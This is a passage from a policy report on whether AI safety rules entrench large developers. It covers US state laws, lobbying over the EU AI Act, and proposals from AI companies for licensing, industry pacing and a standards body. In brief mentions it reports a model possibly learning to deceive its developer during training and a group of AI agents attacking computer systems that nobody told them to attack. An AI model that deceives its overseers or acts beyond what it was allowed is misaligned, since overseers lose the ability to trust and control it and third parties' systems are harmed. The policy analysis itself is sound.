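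The arithmetic supports his first point. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million after five years. In a 2025 forecast for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected 103 to 306 models to exceed the EU's limit by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 to exceed 10²⁶ operations. They also considered a moving limit, which would cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. It would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. These are counts of models, and one company may train many of them.

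The states' revenue test deals with much of this problem. Cheaper computing will turn more start-ups into frontier developers, but they will have only light duties, such as short model reports and incident reports, until their revenue reaches $500 million. The EU has no revenue test, so Ng's objection is stronger there. The Commission can raise the EU limit without new legislation, but it does not rise automatically. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

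Ng's second point has some early support. Illinois required an audit less than a year after California passed a law without one, and New York politicians are already discussing stronger powers. But New York cut its fines and moved to a revenue test before its law took effect, so duties have not grown in every respect.

Ng's alternative, regulating uses of AI, might burden far more small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users whenever AI influenced important decisions such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's software decides who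 sees the advertisement. They add that some dangers, such as a model learning to deceive its developer, begin in training, so a rule about uses comes too late and users can do little about them. Ng could fairly reply that Texas drafted its bill badly and that a narrower rule about uses would cost companies less.

### Contracts, open models and reputation

Large developers could use contracts to pass some of their duties on to smaller businesses. To detect incidents, a developer might require its customers to keep records or report suspicious activity. The Illinois auditor must also look at the internal controls that apply to a developer's contractors, so a small data supplier might have to produce paperwork. Counting only the companies that the law covers would miss these costs. None of the state laws requires such contracts, and a supplier's customers may already demand the same records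 for security reasons. The better comparison is with the GDPR, under which websites dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, although the law did not require it.

The state laws mostly accommodate open models, whose developers cannot control later use. A developer must report an incident only after discovering it, which may never happen, and the security section of its framework covers only weights it has not released. The laws also omit the duty of care in SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. That bill would have let the state sue a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

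A start-up that downloads another company's frontier model and adjusts it slightly should not become a frontier developer under the state laws. The definition is based on how much computation the start-up itself used, and a slight adjustment takes far fewer than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the start-up still depends on a large developer being willing to publish its model's weights. A large developer may keep its next model private if it has committed in its own framework to safeguards that it cannot maintain after publishing the weights.

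The EU exempts open models from some of its ordinary documentation duties but not from the systemic-risk rules. The largest version of Meta's open Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by Meta's account, which puts it above the European limit and below the American one. The European rules therefore require Meta to reduce systemic risks from a model that anyone can alter. This requirement could discourage developers from publishing open models in Europe and leave smaller companies more dependent on models they must rent.

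Compliance can also improve a company's reputation. Once New York publishes its list of registered developers and Illinois companies publish their audits, a hospital or bank may treat a name on the list as a sign of quality. A small developer cannot get onto New York's list because only large ones file. It could pay for a voluntary audit, but then it would lose the benefit of its exemption. Registration certifies nothing about a model's safety, but a small developer would still lose sales to buyers who assume it does. Neither the list nor the audits have begun, so nobody can yet measure the effect.

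### Regulating companies instead of models

In a paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying regulation based on the developer rather than its models. Ball is a policy writer who joined the Trump White House after working on the paper, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

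They argue in part that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Computation is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a run that failed halfway. States might decide differently, so the same model could be above the limit in one state and below it in another. Developers would have a reason to keep models just under the limit, and regulators would then have to inspect training records to catch them, which would cost both sides some money without improving safety.

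Some dangers also come from the company as a whole. It might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or to vet an employee who could sabotage its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which reaches the limit alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous if the bank's internal processes fail. American law often regulates banks according to their size. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts with the individual product, which suits an industry where development is slow and a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

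Regulating companies rather than individual models would also simplify disclosure. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each "new" model has to define what counts as new. A law aimed at the company can require regular reports on any major new capabilities or dangerous behavior, plus an extra report before a particularly risky decision.

A company could try to stay under the $1 billion threshold by spreading its spending across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be easy to spot among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from companies below the threshold. They argue that regulating the largest companies would still be necessary in that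 case but might not be enough, and they admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

The three state laws already combine both approaches. A single model above 10²⁶ operations brings a company under the law, revenue determines how much it must do, and many of the duties concern its internal management. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers has only light duties in California, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, which uses research spending instead of revenue, would cover it fully. Their version makes more sense for safety, because an unprofitable company can train a dangerous model. It would do little harm to competition, since even a $10 million compliance program is 1 percent of a $1 billion research budget.

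Exempting small companies makes the rules less likely to shield large ones from competition, but it may increase the risk that the large companies capture the regulator and weaken the rules. The regulator deals with the same few companies year after year. Those companies can organize easily and hold most of the technical information, and few other people follow the details. Huntington's account of the Interstate Commerce Commission suggests that if the public loses interest, a regulator that needs allies could turn to the companies it regulates.

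### Disclosure and the power to stop a release

New York's law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the costs. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Although the rule is worded like a license requirement, the law gives officials no authority to reject a statement because they think a model is unsafe or the market has enough developers already. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, could refuse an airline its certificate. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid share.

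The state laws also let a company write much of what it must follow. It must keep to its published framework, so a developer that promised to withhold a model with certain dangerous abilities could be fined for releasing it. It may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore be punished more easily for breaking its promises than for promising too little. This is a weakness in a safety law, but it also means there is no official veto that established firms could use against a competitor.

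The EU goes further. Developers don't need approval before they release a model, but the Commission can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall one that poses a serious risk. A wrongful recall could destroy a company with only one product, while a company with many could survive it. But a regulator with this power must first identify a problem with a particular model, whereas under a licensing system a newcomer must convince the regulator before it can earn anything.

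*New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use. Governor Hochul has also said that the state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If developers had to pass a licensed audit before each release, a shortage of auditors would delay every company, and those still earning money from older models could withstand the delay longest. A limit on computing power would help challengers if it held back the leaders' next models, but it would protect the leaders if it took effect after they had trained a powerful model and kept others from training an equal one.

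## How companies shaped the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act is an unusually good test of the claim that incumbents write AI rules, because officials released many of the companies' lobbying papers under freedom-of-information laws and successive drafts show what changed and when. The first version, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI. The final version, in 2024, had some, but fewer than the European Parliament wanted. Between the two versions, large American developers and two European start-ups lobbied for lighter requirements.

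The European Commission proposed the law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then each adopted their own version, and negotiators for all three institutions worked out a compromise in closed meetings called trilogues.

### The drafts of 2022

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. It did not mention general-purpose AI, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That left a gap, because a company may sell one model that its customers put to hundreds of uses, some of them high-risk.

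In June 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council, proposed exempting developers of general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules if they excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. Developers would lose this exemption if they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. In Parliament, a draft from April would have classified a system as high-risk if it wrote text that readers could mistake for a person's.

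OpenAI answered both drafts in a white paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. It asked for several specific changes:

- The Council should replace the misuse clause. A developer would keep its exemption if it excluded high-risk uses, regularly checked for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.
- Parliament should drop the clause about human-seeming text and rely on a separate duty to label AI-generated content.
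- Developers should be able to make safety updates without a new official assessment, unless they could reasonably expect the update to cause harm.

OpenAI had a fair argument about the misuse clause. A developer that never looked for misuse would have no reason to suspect any, so it could keep an exemption that a more careful company lost. But OpenAI's proposed wording would also have exempted companies for taking precautions that OpenAI said it was already taking.

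In the same month, the software trade group BSA and other industry associations urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the law altogether, in BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022). In a paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the US government objected to making every developer follow the Act's risk-management rules, arguing that developers may not know how customers use their systems.

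The Council gave the companies only part of what they wanted. Its position of December 2022 kept the misuse clause and applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the details for the Commission to work out later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* links this delay to an intense push by large technology companies. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and its reports are the fullest account of this lobbying. The delay may also have had a simpler cause, since ChatGPT had come out only days earlier and governments had little idea what they were regulating.

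### Parliament's Article 28b

In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading its work on the Act, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a center-right MEP, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. By June, Parliament had dropped the idea and written a new Article 28b for "foundation models", its term for models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

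Article 28b required developers to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models also had to disclose that their models' output was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Parts of Parliament's text matched OpenAI's requests. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that Parliament left out the clause about human-seeming text. It also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which fit OpenAI's argument that drafting a job description should not count as high-risk. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported a separate category for foundation models. The text was Parliament's opening position for the trilogues, although Perrigo described it as final.

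OpenAI did not get everything it wanted. It and Microsoft had argued that the EU should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, but Article 28b regulated the models themselves. The new duties were also demanding, and researchers at Stanford University found that developers largely failed to meet them at the time.

### Counting the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings about AI that MEPs had registered in 2023. Of these, 67 percent (185) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 percent in 2019–2022. About one in ten were with civil society groups. The busiest month was March, when MEPs were debating the high-risk label.

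The count used data collected on October 12, 2023, by Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament. The researchers included a meeting if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and they classified each lobbyist from public information. They also found that senior Commission officials had 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 (87 percent) were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

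Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the Commission figure for 2023 at 78 percent and did not explain the difference. The later figure may cover more of the year or use different categories. Either way, companies had far more of these meetings than anyone else.

The counts are weak evidence of what companies wanted or got. Under this method, a publisher asking for stricter copyright rules would also count as industry. Unlike the Commission, MEPs do not have to answer freedom-of-information requests about their meetings, so outsiders rarely know what lobbyists told them.

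### Amendments for the trilogues

Companies made more specific requests once the trilogues began. Google and Microsoft sent member governments several position papers, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Both companies opposed the copyright summary.

Meta gave governments a 134-page table similar to the one the negotiators were using, which set out the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions in three columns and left a fourth for the agreed text. Meta filled the fourth column with its own wording for dozens of articles and gave reasons for each change. Few campaign groups had the resources to produce such a document. To prove that the table influenced the Act, someone would have to compare Meta's wording with the final text line by line,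 and Corporate Europe Observatory did not publish such a comparison.

In October the negotiators considered a top tier of "very capable" foundation models that would face regular outside checks. The press reported the plan on October 17, but in a paper dated October 13, Microsoft had already asked governments to focus only on the most capable models. Microsoft therefore seems to have known what negotiators were discussing privately. Google instead called for rejecting the top tier.

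### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the November deadlock

On November 10, 2023, the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models. *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a critical Verfassungsblog commentary by Jascha Bareis, reports that Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted developers of "high-impact" models to test them before release and face outside audits afterward. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Bareis objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed such a code, and that breaking it would carry no penalty.

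The companies closest to these governments were start-ups rather than incumbents, and they hoped to compete with the American leaders. Mistral, founded in Paris in the spring of 2023, had 22 employees. Aleph Alpha, a German company, also built language models.

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former digital minister and an early adviser to the company. As minister in 2022, he said that Europe needed more regulation, but in 2023 he argued that Parliament's text would in effect prohibit European language models. He helped start an open letter against the text, which 150 European companies signed. People from Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, had dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterward that he had been able to say something one week and see the state announce it the next.

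Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the EU should regulate applications but not models, and the German government took up the same argument.

This is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, because it shows a government making a particular request after the start-ups had made it. But both governments already had reasons to listen. They wanted a European competitor to OpenAI, and in April 2023 an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry had recommended raising the ministry's profile in AI. The start-ups may have changed the governments' minds or supplied arguments for a policy the governments already favored.

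The start-ups also used the moat argument. The open letter warned of "disproportionate compliance costs", and its supporters presented lighter rules as a way to help Europe compete with the United States. Google and Microsoft, which wanted many of the same changes, could benefit from this campaign without leading it.

In February 2024, two months after the final deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the partnership during the negotiations. He reported that people involved in the Act had noticed large American companies lobbying less toward the end, when Mistral was making their case for them. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

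Corporate Europe Observatory repeats this suspicion but offers no document showing that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had enough reason to act alone, since Article 28b would have applied to its own models. Microsoft's €15 million was also small compared with the €105 million that Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding. The timing justified an inquiry but does not prove that Microsoft was behind the lobbying.

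### What the final Act kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It combined documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models with the systemic-risk rules for a smaller group of them (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the deal removed most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

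The companies won some of their requests and lost others.

| Request | Made by | Rule in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not models | OpenAI, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha | Models have their own rules |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Developers of the most powerful models must test them but may do so themselves |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Models still in research or development are exempt |
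| Drop the copyright disclosure | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Developers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Limit disclosure of AI use to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Disclosure rules also cover chatbots and generated text |
| Drop or narrow environmental reporting | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Developers must document energy use but not wider environmental effects |

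The copyright rules may have survived because publishers, writers and musicians had money at stake and organizations to represent them. No comparable industry backed outside testing. This fits Stigler's view that well-organized producers usually prevail, but here producers were on both sides.

Whether the lobbying weakened the law depends on which earlier text it is compared with. The final Act was much stricter about general-purpose models than the Commission's 2021 proposal, but more lenient than Parliament's text of June 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory treats Parliament's text as the public interest, but Carpenter and Moss's test requires an argument for that. Someone could reasonably reply that its Article 28b required assessments of risks to democracy and the environment, which nobody yet knew how to do well.

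### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply. According to Euronews (2025), thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began writing it in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment.

Not all participants had the same access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that model developers attended special workshops with the experts leading the work. About 350 other organizations could not attend and, according to insiders, never received the minutes. At the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

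Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. A voluntary code achieves little if developers refuse to sign it, which was a practical reason to consult them closely and gave them bargaining power that campaign groups lacked.

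The clearest match between a company request and a change to the draft concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for assessment of this risk to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from the same source. The experts may still have accepted the companies' argument on its merits, for instance because discrimination depends heavily on how a customer uses a model.

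The copyright rules also became softer. The second draft required developers to carry out checks on data they obtained from others. The third required only "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, had proposed the same standard. But lawyers use the phrase constantly, so its appearance in both documents is weak evidence that the paper influenced the draft.

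Some of the MEPs who had negotiated the Act accused the Code's drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, in a letter quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the MEPs were worried about pressure from the Trump administration as well as from American companies. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. This political pressure makes it harder to tell how much the companies achieved by themselves.

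The companies did not win every argument about the Code either. The German register paper had opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments, but the final version of the Code, published in July 2025, still called for developers to bring in outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed the Code, and Meta refused.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the finished Code could still be useful well beyond Europe. It also notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical. At the time, the Commission refused companies' requests to delay enforcement of the Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The EU later postponed parts of the Act. Campaign groups attribute its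 decision to reopen the law largely to lobbying, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports.

### Weaker rules rather than a moat

The large companies mostly did not ask for expensive, universal duties that could protect them from competitors. Google wanted to drop the top tier of rules, which would have removed a burden from the leading companies. Microsoft wanted to regulate only the most capable models, which would have left the costs with companies like its partner OpenAI and spared most of their challengers. The challengers also wanted lighter rules.

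Small businesses could still have lost out if duties had shifted from model developers to the companies that use their models. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses. These companies are often smaller than the ones that build the models. Bareis warned that the French, German and Italian plan would pass compliance costs to thousands of small firms and public agencies. Shifting the duties would have saved large developers money, but it would not have kept new developers out, because they would have avoided the same duties.

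If this was capture at all, it therefore looks like the kind that weakens rules. The companies clearly tried to reduce their obligations, and several drafts moved closer to what they wanted. The evidence of their influence is strongest for outside checks on models and for the treatment of discrimination in the Code. Even there, the companies' access to officials and the similar wording don't rule out that officials would have made the same choices anyway.

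### Interviews, news articles and public comments

American experts have described a similar pattern. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mainly about the United States. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of these three thought that AI developers were not yet trying to keep competitors out because they had not successfully commercialized their products. That reason no longer applies to the largest developers. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost $1 billion.

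Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured US policy. When Wei and colleagues asked how companies exert influence, experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a threat in a race with China. Experts in 13 interviews mentioned direct advocacy. These counts reflect what the experts considered important and do not measure how often each method worked.

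The 27 mechanisms that the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) identified cover a much wider range of conduct. Among the most common were disregarding existing laws and interpreting them in self-serving ways, which may be harmful but do not necessarily change any rule. The choice of articles also affected the results. The researchers took 25 articles from a collection they had gathered on capture and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters.

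The articles were also difficult to classify. Two people coded each one, and before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and none in common for 35. The researchers state that their results do not show whether these mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. It examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

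Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so some firms may leave the detailed argument to them. The study did not measure whether any comment changed an agency's decision. It also could not cover private contacts, such as the developers' workshops in Brussels, where companies can also make their case.

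## Licensing and standards that leading AI companies propose for themselves

The large AI developers mostly asked the EU for lighter duties, but several have since asked the US government for binding ones, including a federal power to keep an unsafe model off the market. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, so these requests are the best current evidence that early AI rules could protect established companies from new competitors. None of the requests had become federal law by early December 2026.

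### From Altman's license to Amodei's testing law

In the best-known early proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had asked EU officials for lighter rules. In autumn 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and other lab leaders of attempting regulatory capture.

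A license of this kind controls entry, because a newcomer with money, researchers and chips would still need permission to work at the frontier. OpenAI wrote in the same month that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licenses or audits. That exemption would protect small developers but not a company trying to overtake OpenAI, which is the kind of company a license would have to stop to protect OpenAI's lead.

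Altman later reversed himself, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. His reversal fits poorly with the view that OpenAI has consistently sought licensing to keep out competitors, although he may have been adjusting to an administration that disliked AI rules.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more detailed request in June 2026. His company had until then supported disclosure laws such as California's. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to promote it. Its main elements are:

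- Outside testers must examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
- The government may block a model that presents unacceptable risks. It may use this power only for the four listed risks, and the law must guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.
- Either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects may do the testing.
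- Developers must protect their models' weights from theft and promptly report incidents involving the four risks.

Unlike an airline seeking a route, a developer under this system would not have to show that the market needed it, and existing developers would have no formal chance to object. But Amodei does not say in his essay whether a developer must wait for the government's decision before releasing a model, a delay that would be hardest on newcomers.

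The duty to protect weights could matter even more, since developers of open models publish theirs. Taken literally, it would stop them from publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. The three state laws make an exception for released weights, but the essay doesn't propose one.

### Slowing down together

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed three steps:

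1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday.

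In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a possible law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training as well as releases. The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), which also appeared in Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), describes both proposals.

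In most industries a cartel restricts the quantity its members sell. AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly restricts competition in a similar way. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mostly to stop customers from switching to a competitor's better model. If only one company halves this spending, it saves $10 billion but loses customers. If all four agree to halve it, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers, who wait longer for improvements. The companies would gain from this even if they all sincerely wanted more time for safety work.

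A waiting period can preserve or shrink the leading company's head start, depending on which models it covers. Suppose one company could start using a new model for research in January, and its closest rival could start using an equally good one in May. If both must wait 90 days, they start in April and August, and the gap is still four months. If the rule covers only models more capable than any already in use, the rival doesn't have to wait, and the gap shrinks to about one month.

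Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the suspicion that Amodei's September plan served Anthropic's own interests. Anthropic was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to go public. A company in that position loses less from a slower race than one trying to catch up. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but doubted that the industry should police itself.

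### A standards body modeled on FINRA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

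Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, tests and registers brokers, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel people from the business. Its power comes from a law that requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to join. The same law puts FINRA under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

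SAFA would have neither feature at first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body on the FINRA model on July 14, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), and the three companies originally wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

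According to 李, who gives the fullest account, SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier safety promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department's small testing center could not keep up.

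SAFA's membership was also undecided. The working group did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although more capable models from them could qualify later. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Exclusion would save these developers some money, but they might have no say in standards that they later had to meet. Some people in the industry worried about this, particularly for open models.

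Something similar happened with electrical wiring. Many American states and cities adopt a private association's electrical code as law. In 1980 the association was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, and makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the largest producer of steel conduit could be liable under antitrust law.

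Even without becoming law, SAFA's standards could keep out competitors if hospitals, insurers or government buyers insisted on them. That would matter less if any developer could apply for certification on the same terms as the founders and vote on changes to the tests.

As of September 28, SAFA was still a plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had not said how it would enforce its standards. 金融界 reported that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. His appointment would give SAFA good political connections and would also be an example of the movement between government and industry that economists study as a route to capture.

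The next day, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on frontier models: controls during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other."

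### Antitrust law and safety agreements

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is probably antitrust law. American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it did any harm.

Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to pause. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. The developers could make a better argument, for instance that a test had found a specific danger, but they might still lose.

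The government can already reduce the legal risk in some cases. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but states and private parties can still sue. A private party that wins can normally collect three times its losses. A 2004 law limits damages against standards bodies that notify the government and use open, balanced procedures, but it does not give the same protection to the companies that take part.

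Full protection would therefore require an act of Congress. How much it threatened competition would depend on what it covered:

| Agreement between developers | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|
| Share details of incidents and security flaws | Small, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Use the same safety tests | Small if the tests are fair, but they could favor the founders' models |
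| Withhold any model that fails a test | Larger, because one company's release would depend on rules its competitors helped write |
| Limit how fast everyone improves their models | Largest, because it restricts the main way in which developers compete |

An antitrust exemption could also weaken safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers with a similar exemption could agree not to adopt an expensive safeguard until all of them were ready, which would remove the pressure on any one company to do better.

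A law that set the pace directly would avoid most of these problems, because developers would obey a government rule rather than an agreement with competitors. Amodei moved toward this approach in November, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby together for such a law, even if it would hurt their rivals.

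### Federal access and the order against Anthropic

The federal government has gained some control over model releases without Congress passing a licensing law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing frontier models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

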